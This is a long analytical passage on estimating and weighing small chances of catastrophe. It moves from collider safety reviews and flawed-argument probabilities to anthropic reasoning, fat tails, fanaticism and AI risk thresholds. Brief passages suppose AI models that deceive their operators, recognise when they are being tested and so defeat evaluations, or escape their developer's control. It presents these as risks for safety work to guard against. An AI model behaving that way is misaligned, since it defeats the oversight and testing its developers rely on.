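Kent later guessed at how the mistake happened. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly not have survived. If the chance at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, the Moon's survival sets a 95% upper limit of three in 10,000 on the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC. The physicists withdrew the reassuring language and tightened their limit tenfold. By Kent's account, the government had already approved the experiment partly on the strength of the original version.

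CERN commissioned its own safety review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many comparable collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, whereas the LHC could create something slow enough to stay.

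For microscopic black holes, Ellis and colleagues therefore gave several arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Accepted physics implies that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, and the charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

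Ord and colleagues praised its thoroughness but doubted that it was enough. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the total probability had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

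This is too harsh on a layered argument. A flaw in one layer doesn't invalidate the others, so the danger remains only if they all fail. Even then, the LHC could make black holes only if space had suitable extra dimensions, which is speculative. These points suggest that the chance of disaster given a flaw is small, but they aren't enough to calculate it.

Some of the physicists' confidence was also excessive. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety review, cited probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000 and the chance of disaster given a flaw was one in a million. The chance of disaster from a flawed argument would then be 10^−10, which is 10^30 times Mangano's figure. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this doesn't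 show who was right, because both sides considered that by far the most likely outcome.

### Where the two inputs come from

Retractions and error counts give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Smaller errors are much more common. About 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Kent's own paper overstated one of the collider limits by a factor of two, and the error stood for 12 years. Most such errors don't overturn a conclusion, so the rate of fatal flaws should be well below the rate of all errors.

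An assessor can also consider the theory, the model and the calculation separately:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

If these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2%. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One paper on strangelets took about 30 steps to reach a limit of two in a billion per year. With a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times that limit.

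AI developers' safety cases are long arguments too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to turn confidence in each part of an argument into confidence in its conclusion. In the simplest case, where the argument needs 20 independent claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the chance that the whole argument holds is only about 82%.

Nobody has comparable records of how often disaster follows a flawed argument. A flaw removes one reason for thinking disaster unlikely, without making it likely. A sensible starting point is the probability one would have given without the argument. That probability is easier to estimate for some AI risks than for colliders. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help with a biological weapon, but the tests behind that claim are faulty. The assessor can still ask how often the model refuses, how many users would try,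 and what else they would need. The assessor would have much less evidence for estimating the risk from a model that tries to deceive its operators.

Both inputs are uncertain, so it makes sense to try several values. This table starts from a report that gives a risk of one in a billion.

| Chance of a flaw | Total if a flaw leaves a 1 in 10 risk | Total if it leaves 1 in 1,000 | Total if it leaves 1 in 1 million |
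|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

The report's figure is roughly right only if disaster would be very unlikely even with a flawed argument.

### Black swans as gaps in the model

When an argument concludes that a disaster is impossible, P(X, given A) is zero, and any remaining probability of the disaster comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A black swan is this extreme case, in which the model leaves out the event or its cause.

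The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the relevant physics but applied it too narrowly. Lord Kelvin could not have known the relevant physics when he estimated the Earth's age from its heat, because nobody knew about radioactivity. He arrived at 20 to 40 million years, about a hundredth of the true age. Varying the inputs of either model would not have revealed what was missing.

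Lee and colleagues trace some black swans to misperception rather than to a changing world. Their example is Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that collapsed within 72 hours in 2008. The government's estimate of the losses the bank could withstand stayed the same throughout, so they attribute the collapse to a change in what investors believed. They define such a black swan as an action in a particular situation that people wrongly consider impossible and whose payoff they overestimate.

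They compare the real world mathematically with the world as people perceive it. When each choice leads directly to a fixed payoff, misperception does no harm, because it distorts the payoffs without changing their order. But with just three possible situations and two steps, misperception can make people choose the wrong action. More experience doesn't necessarily help, because if people misperceive that experience in the same way, their beliefs converge on the perceived world instead of the real one. Similarly, an evaluator who mistakes a dangerous behaviour for a harmless one would grow more confident with every test.

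It is less clear whether people give rare losses too much weight or too little. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, most people pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss is 10. But their formal model assumes that people give rare losses too little weight, which would make the insurance look like a bad deal. They show that misperception can produce black swans, but they don't show how often it does.

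### What survivors cannot observe

Estimates from history may also be flawed because we could not be here to study the record if it included our own extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes extinction-level hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, look rarer than they are.

In their example, each planet has a 50% chance of a supereruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets, about 500 have no eruption, 50 have one that the inhabitants survive, and 450 have one that kills everyone. Only 9% of the 550 planets still inhabited have an eruption in their past, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. If eruptions always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its records, however high the true chance.

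Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already made this objection to using the Earth's survival as evidence that colliders are safe, and used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the big bang. From this they calculated that such catastrophes happen at most about once per billion years. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so the yearly risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion. RHIC had been running for five years before they published this answer to the objection.

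Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survivors don't need to correct their estimates. If we add 1,000 safer planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10%, about 900 of them have no eruption. An observer with a clean record could then be on any of 1,400 planets, 500 of them dangerous, so the chance of being on a dangerous one is 36%. Someone who ignored survival would compare the 50% chance of a clean record on a dangerous planet with the 90% chance on a safer one, and also get 36%. Taking survival for granted gives 48%, because it overlooks that observers are more likely to survive on safer planets.

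The dispute is about whether our own survival counts as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and concludes from our survival that fatal eruptions are rare. On this argument, we have the same evidence as the Martian, so we should draw the same conclusion.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Russian roulette to argue that surviving a risk is evidence about its size. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random and, after surviving the first round, can keep it or switch for the second. Players who always keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who always switch survive both about once in 1,000. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, there would be no reason to keep it.

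*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* considers the Cold War under two standard rules for reasoning from one's own existence. Suppose the chance of extinction was either 99% or 10%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Under either rule, having survived lowers the probability that the chance was 99% to about 1%.

These replies are persuasive, but the underlying theory is still disputed. Thomas's analysis assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when those chances affect how many observers exist. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) has since proposed another framework for such problems.

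The difference between the methods can be small. For the kind of cosmic catastrophe in the collider debate, Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between events, at 95% confidence, while Thomas's direct use of survival gives 4.5 billion. The choice of method matters more for the natural extinction rate of our own species, which *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates. If humans needed nearly all of their 200,000 years to become able to study their past, the correction for survival would make their record of survival almost worthless as evidence, whereas Thomas's method would still give it full weight.

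Even at full weight, 80 years without a nuclear war only puts the 95% upper limit at nearly 4% a year.

### What an assessor can do

The simplest safeguard is to have someone else derive the estimate again from the raw data, without seeing the original working. Kent recommends experts with no stake in the project. Ord and colleagues suggest a "red" team that tries to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively, with each criticising the other's work. They also suggest checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

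A new system needs a new derivation of its risk estimate. When physicists proposed a collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the black-hole analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, using an improved method and including astrophysical sources that earlier work had left out.

Repeating a calculation doesn't help if the theory behind it is wrong, so the assessor also needs different kinds of argument. Suppose three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and any one of them, if sound, would be enough to show that a system is safe. If the flaws are independent, all three arguments are flawed one time in a million. If a tenth of each argument's flaws have a common cause, as with the reactor pumps, all three are flawed about one time in 1,000. Three sets of tests on an AI model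 might all fail because the model recognises when it is being tested. A test of its abilities, a limit on what it can access and a monitor outside the model are less likely to fail together.

An assessor can also state a floor, a probability below which no estimate from a given kind of argument is believable. The formula supplies one:

floor = P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

If the chance of a flaw in the analysis is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the floor for the estimate is one in a million. A developer whose analysis gave one in a billion would still have to report one in a million, and could lower that figure only by making a flaw less likely or less dangerous, not by refining the same calculation.

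A floor makes sense where there is a plausible route to disaster and little experience of it. Lottery operators don't need one to calculate chances far below one in a million correctly, because the mechanism is simple and they know it well. Dropping a pencil doesn't call for a floor either. Ord and colleagues point out that there is no plausible way for that to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

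The probability floor also limits how confident an estimate can be, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a product is. A regulator who added up floors of one in a million for 10,000 AI products would get a 1% chance of disaster, even if every product were harmless.

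## Deciding how much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves

After estimating the chance of a catastrophe and allowing for errors in the estimate, someone still has to decide how to respond. A developer who puts the chance at one in 1,000 could accept it, spend heavily to halve it, or cancel the project. The simplest rule is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, add the results to get the expected loss, and pay for any precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

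### Expected loss and value at risk

Suppose two AI systems each have a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of at least $100 million. The first system is bounded, so the loss is always $100 million. The second is open-ended, and one loss in ten is $100 billion while the rest are $100 million.

| Measure | Bounded system | Open-ended system |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99.5% level | $100 million | $100 million |
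| Expected shortfall, 99.5% level | $100 million | $20.1 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $100.9 million |

Value at risk is the same for both systems, although the expected loss is about 100 times as high for the open-ended one.

A company can even lower its value at risk by taking on more danger. Suppose it swaps a 2% chance of losing $1 million for a 0.4% chance of losing $1 billion. Its value at risk at the 99.5% level falls from $1 million to zero, while its expected loss rises from $20,000 to $4 million. Value at risk can also miss a danger that is spread across several products when each is assessed separately. If ten independent products each have a 0.4% chance of losing $1 billion, each has a value at risk of zero, but there is a 3.9% chance that at least one of them causes that loss.

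Expected shortfall avoids both problems, so it is a better guide to how much money to hold in reserve. For choosing between options, expected loss is more useful because it includes every outcome. But it treats a certain loss of $1 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $100 million, and most people would rather lose the $1 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of rational choice. This theory allows for that preference by weighting outcomes by how much they matter instead of by their size in dollars, so losing the last tenth of an income can count for more than losing the first.

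### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is current consumption and η measures risk aversion. When η is 2, a common choice, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this ordinary assumption can lead to an infinite answer:

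1. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, and we know how wide the curve is. Deep falls are so unlikely that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite, even though people would need it badly after a deep fall.
2. In practice, we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. With ten observations, the chance of a fall of more than five estimated standard deviations is about one in 3,700, compared with one in 3.5 million under the bell curve.
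3. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step down divides consumption by the same factor. If that factor is 10, each step makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. But with ten observations, going twice as many steps down is only about 1,000 times less likely, however far down one starts.
4. Far enough down, the value of an extra unit therefore rises faster than the probability falls. Its expected value is infinite, and so is the amount worth paying today for a sure unit of consumption in that future.

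More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough. We can learn a lot about ordinary years from past data, but very little about how often disasters far worse than any on record happen.

Weitzman doesn't conclude that society should spend everything it has. To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own end. Call this value λ. If λ is 100, people would give up about 1% of their consumption to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of the end of civilisation. With η at 2, Weitzman's formulas imply that removing a chance q of that catastrophe is worth

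share of consumption = qλ/(1 + qλ).

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |

Studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of very roughly 100 for a single life. Weitzman thinks the value for a whole civilisation should be much higher, but nobody knows by how much. The amount worth paying to avoid a catastrophe with a one in 10,000 chance is therefore finite, but it could be anything from 1% to half of all consumption. Weitzman's example was climate change, but the paper also lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possibly comparable dangers.

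### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) explains that it requires both that the value of an extra unit of consumption grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the tail be fat enough that the falling probabilities don't offset that growth.

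Nordhaus finds the assumption about utility unrealistic. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society with the assumed utility function would pay even if the probability of impact had a million zeros after the decimal point. Real societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

To check how fat the tail is, Nordhaus fitted a Pareto law to ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15%, and about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. Nordhaus says that with an index of 3, the answer would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considers implausibly high. But he seems to confuse the exponent of the density with the exponent of the survival function. With a tail index of 3, a risk aversion of 3 is enough, and with the index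 of 2.4 for the worst falls, 2.4 would be enough. Economists commonly use values between 1.5 and 4, so the data don't rule out an infinite answer as clearly as Nordhaus suggests. The data also come from single countries that collapsed while the rest of the world carried on, so they are weak evidence about a catastrophe that happens everywhere at once.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already accepted that no society would pay an infinite amount. Limiting the utility function or cutting off the tail removes the infinity. The result is then a large number that depends on the limit chosen, and there is little evidence for choosing one limit over another. The table above supports Weitzman on this point.

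Weitzman also argues that people who can't decide between a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed one. If one expert says a house needs fire insurance and an equally credible expert says it doesn't, the owner should lean towards buying it, because being wrong without insurance costs far more than being wrong with it. This argument is good when insurance is cheap, but weaker when it would take a third of all consumption.

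Nordhaus offers a practical test for whether a decision depends on the far tail. A city deciding how close to a fault line people may build could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and 10,000. If the required distance settles at around 100 metres, the city can stop there. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends on the far tail, and more analysis of ordinary earthquakes won't help. An AI developer could likewise check whether its choice of safeguards changes as it adds rarer scenarios.

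### When a thin tail justifies more spending

When there is a limit to how bad things can get, a fatter tail does not always call for more precaution, as Pindyck (2010) shows in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. In the paper's simple model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T. Pindyck compares an exponential and a Pareto distribution that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming.

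If an extra unit of consumption stops becoming more valuable once warming passes 5°C, its expected value by Pindyck's formulas is 10.4 times its value today under a thin-tailed distribution of warming and 7.9 times under a fat-tailed one. If the limit is 15°C, the fat-tailed distribution gives the higher value, 17.0 times against 13.0. The thin-tailed distribution gives a higher chance of moderately severe warming (22% against 16% for more than 3°C), and this matters more when extreme warming is hardly worse than severe warming.

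Extinction is a limit of this kind for anyone who counts only the people alive today. An AI catastrophe can't kill more than everyone, so the important number is the chance of extinction. The shape of the tail still matters for estimating that chance, but knowing that the tail is fat isn't enough to decide how much to spend.

Pindyck also points out that money spent on one catastrophe leaves less for the others. If there were twelve possible catastrophes and each, taken alone, justified spending 10% of national income, the total would be 120%. A planner who calculates how much to spend on AI safety while ignoring other threats will usually get a figure that is too high.

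A large potential loss doesn't justify spending on a measure that wouldn't prevent it. Nordhaus notes that if no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect the choice of policy, however much they add to the expected loss. The benefit of an AI safeguard likewise depends on how much it reduces the probability of extreme losses.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject cost-benefit analysis for risks of ruin, meaning losses that nobody can recover from, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. Small chances of ruin add up, as they do when an AI agent takes many steps. If an activity has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the total chance is 1% after 100 times, 63% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 50,000. Each gamble seems reasonable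 on its own, but the same reasoning justifies the next one too. Taleb and colleagues therefore want people to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Anyone proposing an activity with such a risk would have to show with near certainty that it is safe. This burden would apply only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. Crossing the road is exempt because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause others. They would also exempt small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would be local, but not genetically modified crops.

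Extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI would be ruin in this sense, but most AI failures, even very expensive ones, would not. A cyberattack that cost $1 trillion would be terrible, but people could rebuild.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the risk stays the same. If every new generation of AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the total chance after 100 generations is 63%. If developers halve that risk with each generation, the total never reaches 2%. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to accept a constant risk indefinitely, but a much weaker reason to avoid a risk that people run once or steadily reduce.

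The claim that ruin is infinitely bad creates a bigger problem. Every option with any chance of ruin, even a cautious one, would have infinite expected harm, so planners couldn't use expected harm to rank them. They would still have to estimate the probabilities of ruin and compare them.

Deciding which risks qualify also requires a judgement about probability. Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops are dangerous because they bypass the slow selection that removes harmful variants. Weitzman considers a disaster from these crops much less likely than one from climate change, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and wild species have withstood them. These writers all take extreme risks very seriously, but they disagree about whether genetically modified crops pose one. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers's objection that extreme precaution needs tacit probabilities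 therefore applies here too.

### The risks of precaution and the tail of benefits

Taleb and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to counter a threat may introduce new systemic risks, so they prefer to remove the source of the danger or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. By that reasoning, keeping an AI system disconnected from the power grid is safer than connecting it and adding a second AI to monitor it.

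Going without a technology can also be dangerous if it would have protected people. Suppose disasters unrelated to AI, such as pandemics and nuclear wars, have a 0.1% chance per year of ending civilisation, and advanced AI would halve that chance. Each year of delay adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, so a ten-year delay adds about half a point. If that delay lowers the risk from AI itself from 3% to 2%, it reduces the total risk, but if it lowers the AI risk only to 2.8%, it increases the total.

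The benefits of AI may also have a fat tail. A few discoveries, such as a cure for a major disease, could account for most of the good it does. The average benefit calculated from a short record would then usually be too low, as it is for harm.

How much a small chance of enormous benefits should count depends on whether the benefits are money or lives. If people have a relative risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth would raise their welfare only as much as losing half their consumption would lower it. A tiny chance of enormous riches therefore can't make up for a similar chance of ruin. Lives are different, because saving ten times as many people seems about ten times as good.

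About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is the same as the expected deaths from a 0.075% chance of killing all 8 billion people. By this count, a one-year pause is justified if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who also values future generations would accept a pause for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever existing, while a pause would only delay the benefits.

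### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Counting future lives can let tiny probabilities dominate every decision. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more the next day by magic. Pascal thinks the chance of this is perhaps one in a quadrillion. The mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times what is in the wallet for handing it over to have a positive expected value.

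Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If his confidence falls faster than the promise grows, raising the offer doesn't help the mugger. But it is hard to justify a rule under which confidence always falls fast enough. The dismal theorem also depends on whether the probability falls faster than the stakes rise.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues for a view that most people find absurd, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism. It holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Maximising expected value means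 funding the research, even if the chance is one in 10^100.

One argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. It seems reasonable to accept a 1% lower chance of winning in exchange for a prize ten times as large, and just as reasonable to do so again. After about 2,300 such trades, the chance of winning is one in 10 billion. Avoiding this outcome requires refusing one of the trades, even though each seems as good as the one before.

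Some theories avoid fanaticism by capping how much the total value of the world can count. Under such a theory, extra happy lives add less when there have already been many. Whether to accept a gamble today could then depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to weigh such probabilities and values has some unattractive feature. A reckless theory gives up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a big enough one. A timid theory sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a slight fall in the chance of winning. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Timidity about losses can mean accepting a vastly worse disaster in return for a slight reduction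 in its probability, which resembles the fault in value at risk.

Bradley Monton instead proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, set his at one in 10,000. A threshold like this gives an immediate reason to refuse the mugger, and it fits how people live, since nobody plans their day around every imaginable accident.

But *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), named after the Nicolaus Bernoulli who suggested ignoring small probabilities, points out that some gambles consist entirely of unlikely outcomes, and nobody should ignore them all. If an AI catastrophe could happen in 1,000 ways, each with a chance of one in 100,000, the total is about 1%. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each way separately would ignore them all. The same problem arises when a risk is divided by year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for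 extinction from AI by 2100 is well above one in 10,000, but spread evenly over 78 years it is about one in 20,000 per year. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore has to apply it to the whole risk from a decision.

### Whether the problem applies to AI

Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are far too high to make concern about it a Pascal's mugging, though critics sometimes dismiss it as one. AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% by 2100. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, while judging current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. These estimates could be badly wrong, but anyone who believes them can take the risk seriously without an unusual theory of tiny probabilities.

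Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the risk matters without counting future generations. A policy that reduced the risk by a tenth would save about 3 million lives in expectation. Whether the policy is worth adopting depends on its cost and on how strong the evidence is that it would work.

Intuition is a poor guide to how much weight a 1% risk of catastrophe deserves, because people often neglect risks that small. In one experiment Wilkinson cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

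Fanaticism becomes relevant when the probability is tiny and the case for acting depends on an astronomical number of future lives. A donor might hear that a grant has a one in 10^15 chance of preventing extinction and that 10^30 future people are at stake. The expected benefit is 10^15 lives, far more than any ordinary charity could save, and it would still be 10^9 lives if the probability were a million times lower. When a conclusion depends so little on the evidence, the donor has good reason to distrust the estimate before deciding whether to accept fanaticism.

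## Setting risk limits for developing and releasing AI

A company can't reopen the debate about small chances of catastrophe every time it wants to release a model. Regulators in older industries settle much of that debate in advance by setting risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm can be before an activity has to stop or change.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

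Aviation has a single target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how British nuclear regulators use two limits instead. A plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

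Unlike a limit on each person's risk, an F/N chart distinguishes 1,000 separate deaths from one accident that kills 1,000 people. It plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people, which is the survival function multiplied by the number of accidents per year. The limit on the chart is a line that this curve has to stay below.

A regulator that tolerates an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 10,000 years still has to choose how steeply the tolerated frequency falls as the death toll rises.

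| Deaths (at least) | Yearly limit, gentle line | Yearly limit, steep line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 trillion |

If a hazard exactly follows the gentle line, each tenfold range of accident sizes adds the same number of expected deaths, about 2.3 per 1,000 years. Accidents that kill 10 to 100 people add as many as those that kill 10 million to 100 million. If the hazard follows the steep line, accidents that kill 1,000 or more people account for only 1% of the expected deaths.

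The two lines fall like Pareto distributions with tail indices of 1 and 2. A hazard with a lower tail index than one of these lines will exceed that line at some death toll, however rare its small accidents are, unless something caps the toll first. A hazard with an index of 0.62, the value fitted to pandemics, could be within the limit at 10 deaths and exceed it at a million.

### A limit for a billion uses a day

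Suppose people use an AI system a billion times a day, or 365 billion times a year. Copying the aviation figure would be a bad mistake, because one catastrophe per billion uses is one catastrophe a day. It makes more sense to start from a yearly limit. At the upper British limit of one in 10,000,

allowed failure rate per use = 0.0001 ÷ 365 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10^−16,

or about one in 3.7 million billion. The British figure is for the death of one person, so there is a good case for a much lower limit on a catastrophe that kills thousands.

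A developer couldn't confirm a rate of one catastrophe per 10,000 years by watching the system, because the rule of three would require 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe. The developer would instead have to estimate the probability of each step that leads to one. Suppose people use the system a billion times a day, and one use in a billion is a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, which makes 365 attempts a year. Suppose also that one in 10,000 people who get real help goes on to cause a catastrophe. The system could then give real help about once a year, or in 0.27% of attempts, and stay within the limit. About 1,100 test rollouts in which the system gave no real help would be enough to check that with 95% confidence, provided the testers' prompts were as good as the attackers'.

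The allowed rate of 0.27% depends heavily on guesses. If one in 100 people who got help caused a catastrophe, the allowed rate would fall to 0.0027%, and the test would take about 110,000 clean rollouts.

The risk of a failure that depends on the model as a whole, such as a model escaping its developer's control, should be measured per release rather than per use. A developer that releases ten models a year would then have to keep each one's risk to about a tenth of the yearly limit.

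### Why developers use capability thresholds

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that requires extra safeguards once a model has it, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers can test for such an ability before a release, but to estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how capable those people are and how well prepared their targets are.

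Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern harm itself. They also allow comparisons between dangers. A company that uses only capability thresholds might accept a one in 100 chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and a one in 10,000 chance from biological weapons without knowing it. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a release by themselves, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using them to choose the capability thresholds:

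1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Model the ways in which a capability could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Base decisions mainly on whether a model has reached that level.

At the time, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model can't get access to it.

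Later work has developed these steps, but the estimates are still unreliable. Murray and colleagues attempted the second step with their models of cyberattacks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power, and recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. Developers' own policies still base their limits on capabilities. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

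### Current rules in Europe and the United States

None of the main European and American rules for advanced AI states a maximum probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Who judges the risk | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer doesn't proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under a framework it publishes | Whatever the framework provides, with fines for breaking it |
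| White House Accord | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | No set limit, but the company fixes any problems found |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Company leaders, with advice from staff and oversight by a board committee | OpenAI holds the model back or adds safeguards |

**The EU Code.** In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Developers that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk and to setting their own criteria for what is acceptable. These criteria are normally tiers of capability, to which developers can add risk estimates. Two companies could therefore both comply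 while accepting very different chances of the same disaster.

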